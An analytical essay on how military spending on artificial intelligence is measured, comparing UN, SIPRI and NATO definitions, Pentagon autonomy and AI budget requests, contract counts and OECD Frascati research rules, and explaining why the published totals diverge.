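The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), which the Secretary-General published in July 2025, contains the 62 submissions received by then for that year. Twenty-three used the standardized form, 23 the simplified form and seven the single figure. Eight were nil reports and one came in another format. Four more submissions arrived later, according to UNODA (2026). In its invitation for the 2026 round, UNODA set the usual deadline of 30 April and promised to publish the replies in its online database.

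The United States, China and Russia were not among the 62. Those three spent 1.48 trillion dollars in 2025, just over half of the world total, according to SIPRI figures reported in AFP's *Global military spending surges on insecurity* (2026). From 2001 to 2010, Russia appeared in all ten annual reports, the United States in nine and China in three.

Even the standardized returns contain many blanks. Australia's return for 2024 listed all 14.1 billion Australian dollars of its procurement under "other" and put dashes against missiles, ships and armoured vehicles. Australia buys missiles, so the dash there cannot mean zero. The 1980 instructions had separate symbols for nothing spent, not applicable and figure not available, but the 2025 document does not show which of these a dash means.

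Secrecy, one of several reasons observers have offered for why so few states report to the UN, explains less than it seems to, because most governments publish some figures. SIPRI found official budget figures for 152 of the 168 states it covered in 2021, while only 43 states reported their 2020 spending to the UN. The 2010 assessment searched online for figures from 90 states that had reported at most once for the years 2002 to 2008. It found no information for 21, a single total for 25 and only a basic breakdown for another 21. Seven had no regular forces or no central government. The remaining 16 published enough to fill in the simplified form, and the assessment suggested that they lacked the political commitment or did not want to release confidential details.

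Weak administration better explains the lack of reports from much of sub-Saharan Africa, where SIPRI's case studies had found poor budget control and widespread spending outside the budget. But it can't explain why big spenders don't report. The forms themselves may put officials off. Wezeman and colleagues reviewed budget documents from nearly 150 countries and found none whose terms and structure matched the standardized form. The simplified form, introduced in 2002, did not lead to a large increase in reporting. The number of reports had already risen to 61 in 2001, after a series of regional workshops. In the years after 2002, about 12 per cent of reports used the simplified form alone, and another 10 per cent included it alongside the standardized one.

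Most of the evidence suggests that states don't report because reporting has little value to the officials who would do it. Many developing countries give similar figures to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and the 2010 assessment raised the possibility that the prospect of financial benefits made the difference. Even sponsors of the UN resolution don't always report. A table attached to a speech by a UNODA director, Ebo (2025), in *Follow-up on Resolutions and Decisions Adopted at the Previous Session*, indicates that 28 of the 32 sponsors had reported. New subjects can attract interest, though. The UN's first request for views on military AI drew 32 replies in 2025, while most recurring requests on other subjects drew fewer than ten.

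UNODA and SIPRI have tried to make reporting easier with the guide and with training workshops, the latest in April 2026. Reporting has recovered since the guide came out, but the recovery has many possible causes, including the war in Ukraine, and the three largest spenders don't need training.

### SIPRI and NATO beside the UN form

SIPRI sends governments its own questionnaire, but fewer states answered it than answered the UN's between 2002 and 2009, so its researchers also use budgets, central bank reports and international statistics. They can therefore add items that a government has left out of its defence budget, if they can find them. Each spring's figures replace all those SIPRI published before (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*), so readers should not mix figures from different editions.

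NATO uses its definition to measure members' spending against a target. In 2025 its members agreed to spend 3.5 per cent of national income a year on core defence by 2035, with a separate 1.5 per cent for a looser category of security-related spending. Core defence spending means payments by a national government to meet the needs of its own armed forces, those of allies or those of the alliance.

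| Item | UN report | SIPRI | NATO core defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | Included, though states often leave them out | Included for military personnel; other veterans' benefits excluded | Included for retired military and civilian staff, whichever ministry pays |
| Paramilitary forces | Included if able to conduct military operations; each state decides | Included if SIPRI judges them trained and equipped for military operations | Included only for the part that could realistically deploy abroad under military command |
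| Civil defence | No column in the current form | Excluded | Excluded |
| Military space | UNODA encourages states to include it and to explain it in remarks | Included | Included when it meets the needs of the armed forces |
| Research | Included, with its own row except on the single-figure form | Military research included | Included, even when a project produces no equipment |
| Aid to other states | Counted by the donor | Counted by the donor | Payments for allies' needs count, as do direct contributions to Ukraine's defence |

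The three definitions cover mostly the same spending but differ on borderline cases. Suppose an interior ministry buys AI surveillance towers for an armed border guard that never leaves the country. The state would decide whether to include the towers in its UN report, SIPRI would make its own judgement about the guard, and NATO would exclude the towers. If the ministry gave the guard military training and made part of it deployable abroad, some of the guard's costs would count toward the NATO target, even though the towers' use had not changed.

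The 2010 assessment found that pensions were the item most often missing from UN reports, followed by support and command costs and paramilitary forces. These omissions can easily change the total more than any difference in how states account for AI.

### Where AI would fall

None of the three definitions lists AI as a separate item. The classifications below are therefore inferences from the definitions' wording, and no UN, SIPRI or NATO ruling confirms them.

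If a defence ministry rents a quarter of a commercial data centre, the whole rent should count under the UN wording, including the computing hours spent on payroll and travel claims, because the armed forces use all of the rented capacity. On the standardized form, the rent would most naturally go under purchased services, for which the 1980 instructions gave travel, postage and printing as examples. That line came to 6.2 billion Australian dollars in Australia's 2024 return, a tenth of the country's military spending, so even a large cloud contract could grow for years before a reader noticed.

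AI software could go in several places on the same form. A subscription would be a purchased service. Software built into a drone would probably be included in the price of the drone, while a separate analysis system might count as electronics and communications. AI research would go in the research row, but the form's rows mix what a state buys with why it buys it. Chips rented to train an experimental targeting model are both a purchased service and research, and the instructions do not specify which row to use. Two armies with identical programmes could therefore report very different research figures. The simplified form has the same problem, and the single figure gives no breakdown at all.

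The choice of line matters little for SIPRI, because its main series gives one total per country and year. That total would include rent, software and military AI research, but a reader could not see any of them separately. SIPRI could also miss some of the spending. If a civilian digital agency paid for cloud capacity that the army used, the cost would fit SIPRI's definition, which covers other government agencies engaged in defence projects. But SIPRI works from open sources, and a budget line for "government cloud services" would not show the army's share.

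NATO counts the military part of a mixed civilian and military activity if a government can account for it separately or estimate it. Members already apply this rule to activities such as airfields and weather services, and a shared government cloud looks similar. Because an estimate is enough, a generous one would help members reach the 3.5 per cent target. In 2026, Asia Pacific Defence Reporter quoted SIPRI researcher Jade Guiberteau Ricard warning that the new targets could blur the line between military spending and other security-related spending.

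NATO's subheadings create a further incentive to buy computing power rather than rent it. Since 2014, members have also aimed to spend at least a fifth of their defence budgets on major equipment, including related research. Servers bought as part of a weapons programme could count towards that goal, whereas renting the same computing power would normally be an operating cost and would not.

All three definitions are weakest on AI research. They clearly cover a defence ministry's own research programme. But the 2010 assessment listed military research funded from a general science budget among the reasons published figures are incomplete, since such budgets often do not separate civil from military work. A science ministry's grant to a university for better image recognition would normally appear in none of the three totals, even if the army later used the resulting model to identify targets.

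## How military AI spending is counted now

According to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, the US Defense Department defines artificial intelligence as technology that performs tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. The definition helps an official decide whether a system uses AI, but not how much of its cost to count as AI. Suppose a ministry buys a missile with software that distinguishes warships from fishing boats. The software meets the definition and the rocket motor does not, but the ministry pays one price for both. If officials count every such missile in full, the AI total will approach the whole weapons budget as the software spreads to more weapons. If they count only the AI that the ministry buys separately, they leave out the software in the missiles.

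The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) calls AI "an overlaying capability that will pervade every system" and gives no amount for it. The same chapter does give amounts for technologies that are easier to separate, such as 59.5 million dollars for a quantum programme and 190.2 million for biomanufacturing.

Without a total, people count military AI spending from available records. They add up labeled budget lines, list projects, or select contracts by supplier or keyword. Recent figures for the US made in these ways range from about $2 billion to more than $90 billion, in large part because the methods count different things.

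### The 13.4 billion dollars for autonomy

At a budget briefing in June 2025, a reporter asked for the Pentagon's total AI request for fiscal 2026 and how it compared with 2025. According to the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a senior official gave neither figure but said that the budget had a separate section for autonomy for the first time. The official said it included 13.4 billion dollars for "autonomy and autonomous systems" and broke that sum down.

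| Part of the request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Unmanned and remotely operated aircraft | 9.4 |
| Systems on the water | 1.7 |
| Software and other capabilities shared by all the systems | 1.2 |
| Underwater systems | 0.73 |
| Ground vehicles | 0.21 |

The official transcript gives 7.34 million dollars for underwater systems, but DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported 734 million from the same briefing. The parts add up to close to the 13.4 billion total only with the larger figure, so the transcript almost certainly contains an error.

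Aircraft made up about 70 per cent of the request. The printed budget uses a broader label, "autonomous and remotely operated systems", which also covers drones that people steer remotely. A Navy official at the briefing cited the purchase of three MQ-25s, carrier-based drones that refuel other aircraft, as an example of the service's autonomy spending. The Department of Defense's *Program Acquisition Cost by Weapon System* (2025) lists the whole MQ-25 programme at 1.14 billion dollars, nearly as much as the shared software for every drone, boat and vehicle.

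The label also left out AI that officials had listed elsewhere in the same budget. They requested $200 million for automation and AI to speed up the department's financial audits. They put AI tools for finding intruders on military networks under cyberspace operations, which had a budget of $5.4 billion. Toh and Ayoub add that the $13.4 billion does not include AI in other surveillance and weapons systems, or software that predicts when equipment will need repair. Counter-drone systems had a separate request of $3.1 billion.

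Even money labelled as autonomy funding was hard to trace. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, searched the justification documents for the words "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The Pentagon's procurement and research accounts had 2,049 lines that year. Such a search includes lines that mention autonomy only in passing and misses lines that describe the same software as "target recognition". It also cannot show how much of a line's money is for the autonomous part.

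News reports nevertheless called the 13.4 billion dollars AI spending, an easy mistake because the official had given the figure in reply to a question about AI. The mistake distorts comparisons over time the most. A commentary in GovExec (2025) put the Pentagon's AI funding for fiscal 2025 at 1.8 to 2.5 billion dollars. Anyone who compared the two figures would conclude that military AI spending was about to grow five- to sevenfold in one year, although most of the 13.4 billion was for drones.

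The fiscal year given for a budget figure is also misleading. The Department of Defense noted on its budget slides that its figures combined the ordinary annual budget with money from a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that Congress passes outside the annual spending acts. An official at the briefing called the reconciliation money "ten-year money". Some of a request for fiscal 2026 could therefore be spent in the 2030s.

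### The requests for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, requested 1.45 trillion dollars for fiscal 2027. The largest requested increase was for a small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over an earlier project to produce thousands of cheap, disposable drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request of 54.6 billion dollars for the group, about 240 times the 225.9 million it had for fiscal 2026.

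The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", up from $13.4 billion under the same label a year earlier. This lets readers compare the two years on roughly the same terms and see that the request quadrupled, but the comparison is valid only if officials did not move existing programmes under that label.

The same book has a second heading, "Drone Dominance", with 53.6 billion dollars. Of this, 39.2 billion is for autonomous systems and is already part of the 54.0 billion, so adding the two headings would count it twice. The other 14.4 billion is for defences against drones. But the Pentagon's comptroller described the 53.6 billion differently when he presented the budget. DefenseScoop (2026) quoted him using the figure for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", with counter-drone technology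 in a separate 21 billion.

This overview also gave a figure for AI, unlike the one for fiscal 2026. The figure, 58.5 billion dollars, covered both AI and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services.

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI Arsenal, a multi-year investment in computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
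| Putting AI into platforms, systems and office work | 6.8 |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network, which help commanders choose and strike targets | 2.3 |
| AI research and development | 2.2 |
| Remainder not itemised | 1.2 |

Later in the book, officials label the whole 58.5 billion as investment in AI, dropping the mention of command and control. They could be right that AI and command and control are inseparable, but a network that carries targeting data would need radios and servers even without AI. Some of the platforms covered by the 6.8 billion for putting AI into platforms may also be drones in the 54.0 billion, so adding the two totals without checking for overlap could count some spending twice.

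Two figures have been published for the computing request. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reported 29.5 billion dollars in fiscal 2027 for the AI Arsenal, which covers secure data centres, supercomputers and graphics chips. The overview lists 46.0 billion under the same name. The smaller sum may be one part or one year of the larger, but Edwards does not explain how they relate. Either way, the Pentagon now has a heading for costs such as a ministry's rental of a quarter of a data centre, since the plan combines government-owned computing centres with commercial capacity for busy periods. The fiscal 2026 autonomy label had no obvious place for such a rental.

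These were still requests in early December 2026, when Congress had not finished the annual defence bill, which authorises spending but does not appropriate money. The House and Senate each had a version by July, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter, found that the Senate text would let the Pentagon set up a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, while the House committee's text would not.

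The Pentagon assumed that Congress would pass a further reconciliation bill with 350 billion dollars for defence, and most of the new money depended on it. The bill was to provide all 46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal and the 39.2 billion for drones, together about three-quarters of everything under the autonomy and AI headings. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department might face "tradeoffs" if the money did not come through.

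Wartime funding requests can also lead to double counting. The Congressional Research Service reported that a supplemental request for operations against Iran in fiscal 2026 could include weapons that the department had already put in its 2027 request. An analyst adding up the requests could then count the same drones in both years.

### Lists of projects

An inventory starts from activities instead of money. Each office lists the AI projects it runs, regardless of which account pays for them or who does the work. This method finds software that military staff write themselves, which contract records would miss, and small uses of AI inside larger programmes, which budget labels tend to miss.

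The Pentagon's inventories are secret, although Toh and Ayoub cite a report that unclassified spending covered more than 800 projects in 2023. A project count gives little indication of cost, since an inventory could have listed Maven as one project throughout its growth. Maven began in 2017 as a pilot that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. It is now a permanent programme, and the Pentagon plans to spend nearly 1.3 billion dollars on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024.

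Reorganisations can also change the count. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's work on imagery, while other parts of the military kept using and paying for the wider system. Two offices might now both list Maven, or each might leave it to the other. The drone project that went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is also hard to assign to one office, because Federal Budget IQ says it moved to an Army-led task force instead. An inventory therefore needs a permanent identifier for each project and the name of the office that reports it.

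A reporting rule could make inventories more useful by requiring each entry to list the year's outlay. Most of the work would then be dividing costs. For example, a project officer would have to decide how much of a surveillance aircraft's cost belongs to the software that analyzes its images. The inventory would at least show which systems' costs the officer had to divide, and an auditor could ask about any missing systems.

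### Contracts by supplier

Contracts are easier for outsiders to find, and the simplest way to sort them is to pick companies known for AI. Toh and Ayoub used procurement records to follow two such companies. In fiscal 2025 the data-analysis company Palantir earned 903 million dollars from defence contracts, and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance systems, earned 912 million. Between 2016 and 2025 Palantir's defence revenue typically grew by 54 per cent a year and Anduril's by 143 per cent.

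These figures show how quickly money is moving to a particular group of companies, which is what Toh and Ayoub wanted to know. They are less useful as a measure of AI spending. Lockheed Martin, whose defence revenue was 76 billion dollars in the same year, could be spending more on AI than Palantir's entire defence revenue without appearing in the count. Anduril's revenue, by contrast, comes from the bodies of its drones as well as the software that steers them.

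Suppliers also buy from one another. Anthropic provides its models to the military through systems run by Palantir and Amazon, and two smaller makers of unmanned vehicles, Saildrone and Shield AI, rely on Palantir for key components. Adding up every company's military sales, including sales to other contractors, would count some government dollars twice, while counting only companies with direct contracts would include the smaller suppliers' share in the larger ones' revenue.

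### How the Brennan Center reached 75 billion dollars

Toh and Ayoub also estimated that AI-related programme costs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis "could surpass $75 billion". Their four examples add up to $66 billion, and a cloud-computing contract they describe next would bring the total to $75 billion.

| Item | Billions of dollars | What the amount represents |
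|---|---|---|
| Army headsets, contract of 2018 | Up to 22 | Contract ceiling |
| Army agreement with Palantir, 2025 | Up to 10 | Contract ceiling over ten years |
| Air Force autonomous aircraft | About 9 | Forecast of spending to 2029 |
| Golden Dome missile shield | 25 | Money that Congress has appropriated |
| Commercial cloud computing, contract of 2022 | Up to 9 | Contract ceiling |

The items differ in how much AI they contain. Golden Dome will use AI to detect and counter missiles, but the $25 billion also has to pay for interceptors and sensors. The cloud contract covers ordinary data storage as well as AI.

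These figures also come from different stages of spending. A contract ceiling limits what the government may buy, and for the headset and cloud contracts it was a poor guide to what the government did buy. Microsoft never produced an effective headset prototype, and the Army has since reassigned that contract to Anduril. Under the cloud contract, the department had placed orders worth about 1 billion dollars, with up to 8 billion more still possible.

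Adding such ceilings to annual outlays also mixes time periods. Suppose the Army spends 1 billion dollars a year under the Palantir agreement. An analyst who adds the full 10 billion to this year's outlays counts ten years of payments in one. If the analyst does the same next year, the two-year total will include 20 billion dollars for the agreement, when the Army has paid 2 billion. The agreement also includes licences for the Maven Smart System, so its payments would overlap with the budget line for Maven.

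The forecast for the Air Force's aircraft has the same problem to a lesser degree. It covers 2025 to 2029, while the programme's request for fiscal 2026 alone was $804 million.

Toh and Ayoub fairly describe their total as a possible future cost. They then call it a modest proportion of the 1 trillion dollar defence budget for fiscal 2026, although the total is spread over several years and the budget covers only one. Their conclusion still holds, because the annual share must be even smaller. But a reader who missed the difference would put AI at about 7.5 per cent of the budget, which their evidence does not support.

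Contracts for data labelling, the work of marking up images and text so that AI can learn from them, show the difference between money spent and a contract's maximum value more clearly. The Army has spent more than 100 million dollars on labelling by the company Scale AI since 2021. The geospatial agency has a labelling contract with another company, Enabled Intelligence, worth up to 700 million. Only the Army's amount is known to have been spent, although the maximum value of the other contract is about seven times as large.

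### The Brookings count of federal contracts

Three professors who have tracked federal AI contracts since 2022 published their latest count in Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). They found AI contracts in records from Leadership Connect, a data provider, and recorded both the money agencies had obligated (legally committed) and the potential value (the most the contracts could pay if agencies used every option). They then sorted the contracts by agency, supplier, industry and pricing method.

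Dawson, Denford and Desouza summarize the main results in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* and also present them in a later article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

| All federal agencies | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI contracts | 961 | 1,743 |
| Money obligated | 675 million dollars | 7.2 billion dollars |
| Potential value | 4.6 billion dollars | 91.8 billion dollars |

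The Defense Department held 1,319 of the contracts in 2026 and 98.9 per cent of their potential value, or 90.7 billion dollars. Across agencies, the potential value of the contracts was almost 13 times the amount committed. The committed total is therefore much closer to actual spending, although it counts money promised but not necessarily paid. The potential value shows how far agencies could increase spending without signing new contracts.

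Denford and colleagues drew this distinction but do not keep to it in their later article, where they describe the Pentagon's 90 billion dollars as "contract spending". They also give the 2024 obligations as 355 million dollars, but the 966 per cent increase they report fits the 675 million in the earlier summary instead.

The count leans towards services and software. Suppliers in two industry categories, professional and technical services and information, accounted for 98 per cent of the spending. Drone makers would normally fall under manufacturing, so few of them can be in the data. The Pentagon's 13.4 billion dollars for autonomy, by contrast, was mostly for aircraft. Neither figure contains the other, so subtracting one from the other would not give the cost of the drones or the software.

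The number of contracts also changes when agencies reorganise their purchasing. The Army's agreement with Palantir replaced 75 contracts, so the count fell sharply while possible spending rose. Money is therefore a better measure, provided that the analyst uses obligations or payments.

### Secret spending and a change of name

None of these methods captures much of the AI spending on intelligence work. Defence agencies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending, and they use separate cloud systems for secret data. Toh and Ayoub report that the contracts for those systems are worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, but public records do not show how much of the computing is for AI.

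A government can include secret programmes in its published defence total without describing them, because one sum can cover many programmes. This is harder for an AI subtotal, since someone has to decide which secret programmes belong in it. A reporting rule could require a single figure for classified AI spending, without further detail. Outsiders would have to trust the figure, but they would still see a sudden jump, and a legislature's intelligence committees could check it against the secret accounts.

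In September 2026 a presidential order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, which could break any spending series that relies on keyword searches. Suppose that 1,000 contracts mention artificial intelligence in one year and 1,500 contracts for the same kind of work follow in the next, half of them under the new name. A search for the old term would find only 750, so purchases would appear to have fallen by a quarter. Analysts can search for both names, but they would have to avoid counting contracts that use both twice, and watch for officials who apply the fashionable new term to software they had never called AI. A rule that defines AI by what a system does, and lists current terms only as search aids, would be less affected by the next change of name.

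### China and Europe

Chinese figures are much less detailed. China's government announces its defence budget as a single annual total, and SIPRI's higher estimate is also one sum for the whole military, so neither shows how much goes to AI. Comparisons of American and Chinese military AI spending therefore usually set an American figure labelled as AI spending against an outsider's estimate for China, and the two may cover quite different things.

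European members of NATO publish more detail, and their national plans sometimes give the cost of a particular project that uses AI. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, for example, Britain promised about £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would use AI to help connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Like the Pentagon's heading for AI and command and control, this figure covers networks as well as AI, and it spans more than one year. It is evidence of a British priority, but it cannot be compared with an annual American request or used to calculate AI's share of British defence spending.

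## Counting research and development

The Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2027 put 2.2 billion dollars under research and development and 46 billion under computing infrastructure. Research may be a larger part of the plan than these categories suggest, because some of the computers will probably train experimental models. An official who counted their cost as research would report a much larger figure.

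Statisticians had the same trouble with laboratories and aircraft prototypes. In 1963 experts from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, met in Frascati, Italy, and agreed on a common way to survey research spending. Governments around the world use the current edition of the resulting manual, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). It defines research and experimental development as "creative and systematic work" done to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications of it.

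An activity must pass five tests to count as research and development. It must be novel, which for a company means aiming at findings that its industry does not already use. It must be creative, so routine changes do not count. It must be uncertain, meaning that nobody can say at the start what the work will achieve or how much time and money it will take. It must be systematic, with a plan, a budget and records. Its results must be transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers could use them. A company that keeps its results secret can pass this last test if it records them for its own researchers.

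### Four AI activities

Designing a new training method, such as one that needs half as many chips, passes all five tests. The engineers cannot know in advance whether the method will work, and the OECD lists more efficient algorithms based on new techniques among its examples of software research. Failed experiments count too. Merely copying a method that rivals already use fails the novelty test.

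The full-scale training run that follows is harder to classify. The manual predates today's large language models, but its rule on prototypes offers a guide. Building and testing a prototype counts as research until the tests are complete, but making further copies does not. On that reading, the first large run with the new method is research, while a later run that repeats the method on fresh data is production.

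Adapting a commercial model for a military user usually does not count as research and development. The OECD excludes customising a product for a particular use, unless the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the base program. If a contractor uses existing tools to connect a chatbot to an army's repair manuals, that work does not count. If the contractor has to invent a way to run the model on a vehicle's small onboard computer, that part could qualify.

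In large weapons projects, the boundary of research can determine how a great deal of money is classified. In one OECD example, a new fighter-bomber has flown successfully, and its developers need up to ten more aircraft to fit it into a wider air-defence system. Much of the flight testing that first combines the parts counts as research, but later trials of the proven system do not unless they reveal a problem that needs new research. The OECD leaves the exact cut-off to "engineering judgement". An AI system that flies the aircraft would go through similar stages, and two honest engineers could disagree by months about when the research ended.

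Data labelling counts as research and development only in some cases. The OECD excludes data collection unless it is an integral part of a research project. Suppose a contractor pays people to mark vehicles in 100,000 drone images. The cost is research if a laboratory needs the images to test a new learning technique, but not if a programme office needs them to refresh a model already in service. The invoice would look the same in both cases, so only the customer can classify the cost.

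Running a deployed model is usually routine work, like keeping daily temperature records, which the OECD gives as an example of something that is not research. But if users find a fault that engineers can only fix through new research, the OECD counts that research. When researchers run finished models as tools, for instance to write code or generate training data, the computing belongs in the cost of the research project it supports.

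### Research for a military purpose

The OECD recommends classifying research in government budgets by the funder's primary objective. In its example, a defence ministry's funding for research on fuel cells to power remote military sites counts as defence, although the subject is energy. Civil research that a defence ministry funds, for example in health or weather forecasting, counts under its civil purpose.

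Classifying research by its funder's primary objective is awkward for AI because a funder often has several aims. A government might pay for a large language model mainly to help its software industry, while expecting the army to use it as well, and the whole sum would count as industry spending. If a new minister ranked the two aims in the opposite order, the whole sum would move to defence without any change in the research. Governments can list secondary objectives in their own records, but the OECD asks them to use only the primary one in international reports.

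Research that universities finance from their general education grants goes under "general advancement of knowledge", whatever its subject. The OECD recommends dividing that heading by scientific field, but makes no such recommendation for defence. The standard table therefore does not show how much of a country's defence research concerns computing. The figures also come from a different stage of spending than the outlays in UN reports, because the OECD prefers final appropriations and advises against using payments.

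### The Pentagon's eight research activities

The Pentagon uses a broader category, "research, development, test and evaluation", and divides it into eight budget activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) gives their definitions. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Code | Budget activity | Example for a drone that recognises vehicles |
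|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Studying why recognition models fail on unfamiliar scenes |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Finding out whether a model could recognise vehicles in radar images |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Trying the model on an experimental drone |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Testing a prototype in realistic conditions |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Preparing the drone for full production |
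| 6.6 | Management support | Running the test range |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrading the model on drones already in service |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programmes | Developing, buying and running mission-planning software |

Total funding was 143.7 billion dollars in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The first three activities, which the Pentagon calls science and technology, received 18.9 billion. Upgrades under 6.7 received 51.8 billion, the largest share.

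The White House budget office leaves 6.7 and 6.8 out of its total for federal research because it does not regard them as experimental development. Removing 6.7 alone would reduce the Pentagon's main research accounts for 2025 from 141.2 billion dollars to 89.4 billion. The budget office also left out 6.6 from fiscal 2017 to 2022 and then restored it, so its series contains breaks that do not reflect changes in research. When an AI project moves from a prototype to an upgrade of a fielded system, it drops out of the White House total but stays in the Pentagon's, even if the same engineers continue similar work.

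The software category, which the Pentagon introduced in its fiscal 2021 request, causes a different problem. According to the budget office, its funds can be used for development, testing, procurement, modification, operation and maintenance. This makes sense for software, which programmers keep changing after people start using it. But a military AI tool in this category can add its entire running cost to the Pentagon's research figure, although most of that cost would not count as research and development under the Frascati tests.

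Conversely, the Pentagon's research total can leave out research done with AI bought as a service. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2008) treats rental charges and contractors' labour as expenses, meaning the costs of running the department. The Defense Acquisition University's *Acquisition of Services*, a guide for officials who buy for the military, classes outsourced cloud computing as an IT service. An office that subscribes to a commercial model would therefore normally pay from operating funds. If its staff then used the subscription to develop a new way of finding submarines, the research total would not change, because spending is counted according to the account that paid.

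Purchase records could help find such work. The U.S. Army's *Appendix HH Subpart* (2025) requires the service to report its commercial cloud spending under codes for different activities, such as moving existing systems to the cloud or developing new software there. A code for research would let the Army find cloud experiments it paid for with operating funds.

### Who pays for the research

Government contracts are the simplest case, although the ministry that funds the research and the company that carries it out may both report it. The OECD keeps the two figures separate to avoid double counting. Research spending can also be missed when it is part of a purchase, such as a very large contract for fighter aircraft that includes a small amount of research the company never reports separately.

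Defence companies also do research that no contract requires. In the United States, they can charge part of the cost of this "independent research and development" to government contracts as overhead. Suppose a company spends 100 million dollars on AI navigation software for drones, and contracts that reimburse its costs make up 60 per cent of its business. The Pentagon could end up paying about 60 million dollars of that cost, spread over bills for trucks, radios and repairs. Its reported total spending would be correct, but none of the 60 million would appear as AI research.

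A reporting rule could ask contractors to declare these sums and then move them from purchases to research. Adding the 60 million to the research line without subtracting it from purchases would overstate the total. The adjustment is impractical when a ministry buys a commercial product at a fixed price, because the seller usually does not itemise its past research.

Investors pay for much of the research on general AI models. Anthropic's projections for 2025, which Epoch AI took from press reports, implied expenses of about $9.7 billion against revenue of $4.5 billion. SIPRI counts only government spending, so its figures exclude investor-funded research even if an army later buys the model.

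Leaving out privately funded research seems right for a model with mostly civilian customers, but less convincing for a start-up that uses venture capital to build targeting software that only an army would buy. A rule based on who pays would leave out the start-up's research until the first sale, and if the company failed, the research would never appear in a government's accounts. A rule based on purpose would include it from the beginning, but the state would need legal power to collect the figures.

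States can also finance military research through civilian ministries, and SIPRI adds an estimate for such research to China's official defence budget. SIPRI's additions increase the budget by about 40 per cent in most years, but they also cover the paramilitary police and other items. Counting the whole increase as hidden research would overstate research spending, and the increase does not show how much of the research concerns AI.

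An estimate of this kind depends on assumptions about how much civilian science funding serves military purposes. For a science budget of 200 billion yuan, assuming that a tenth is military gives an estimate of 20 billion, and assuming a fifth gives 40 billion. Keeping the same assumption each year makes the series consistent but hides any change in the military share, such as when a ministry moves its grants from civilian robotics to drone swarms.

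### Compute and staff

Research statistics were designed around staff. The OECD notes that labour is generally the largest part of current research costs, but recent figures from AI companies show a different pattern. Epoch AI's estimates are in millions of dollars, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Company and period | Research compute | Staff | Research compute per dollar of staff cost |
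|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | At most 2,900 | At least 1.4 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 142 | 48 | 3.0 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 183 | 72 | 2.5 |

The Anthropic staff figure is an upper limit because it includes other costs that Epoch AI could not separate. The Chinese figures come from documents the companies published when they went public. In all three cases the staff figure covers the whole company, so the ratio for researchers alone would be higher.

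A rule that counted only the salaries of research staff and the cost of their laboratories would leave out research compute. Even if every employee were a researcher, salaries would make up only about a quarter of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax, and 28 per cent at Z.ai. Adding only the cost of final training runs would still leave out most of the research compute.

The OECD's cost rules cover computing, but they treat rented and purchased equipment differently. A company reports rent as a current cost in the year it uses the equipment, but it reports a purchase as a capital cost, in full, when it buys the equipment, with no depreciation afterwards. If one developer buys chips for 900 million dollars and uses them for three years, while another rents the same capacity for 300 million a year, the buyer reports three times as much research spending on computing as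 the renter in the first year and none in the next two.

When a company buys computers for both research and other work, the OECD suggests dividing the cost in proportion to the number of research staff who use them, or using a split the company has already calculated, such as shares of time. If 40 per cent of an AI developer's staff are researchers but their experiments take up 70 per cent of the chips' time, dividing by staff would miss about 43 per cent of the research compute. A reporting rule for AI should therefore require companies to divide the cost by chip time.

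Counting people will become even less useful if AI systems take over more of the research. The OECD requires a human researcher in every project, because it regards human input as inherent to creativity. If AI agents designed and ran experiments with nobody directing them, the work would not count as research and development, even if it produced a better training method. A rule for AI spending should drop this requirement, or the most automated developers could report the least research.

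*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research and development (R&D) partly through the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute. Total R&D spending includes labour, compute and other costs. The metric covers safety research and other AI research together.

Epoch AI's figures imply that compute makes up at least 51 per cent of research spending at MiniMax, 59 per cent at Anthropic and 60 per cent at Z.ai. These minimums count everything except the compute for serving customers as research spending. The true shares are probably higher, because some of the staff and other costs are unrelated to research.

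A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but Chan and colleagues note that it could also come from larger training runs, changes in chip prices or waste. They suggest reading it alongside a breakdown of how companies use their compute, to separate spending on training from spending on running models. They consider the breakdown highly sensitive and the spending share moderately sensitive, and recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for both, possibly publishing only industry totals.

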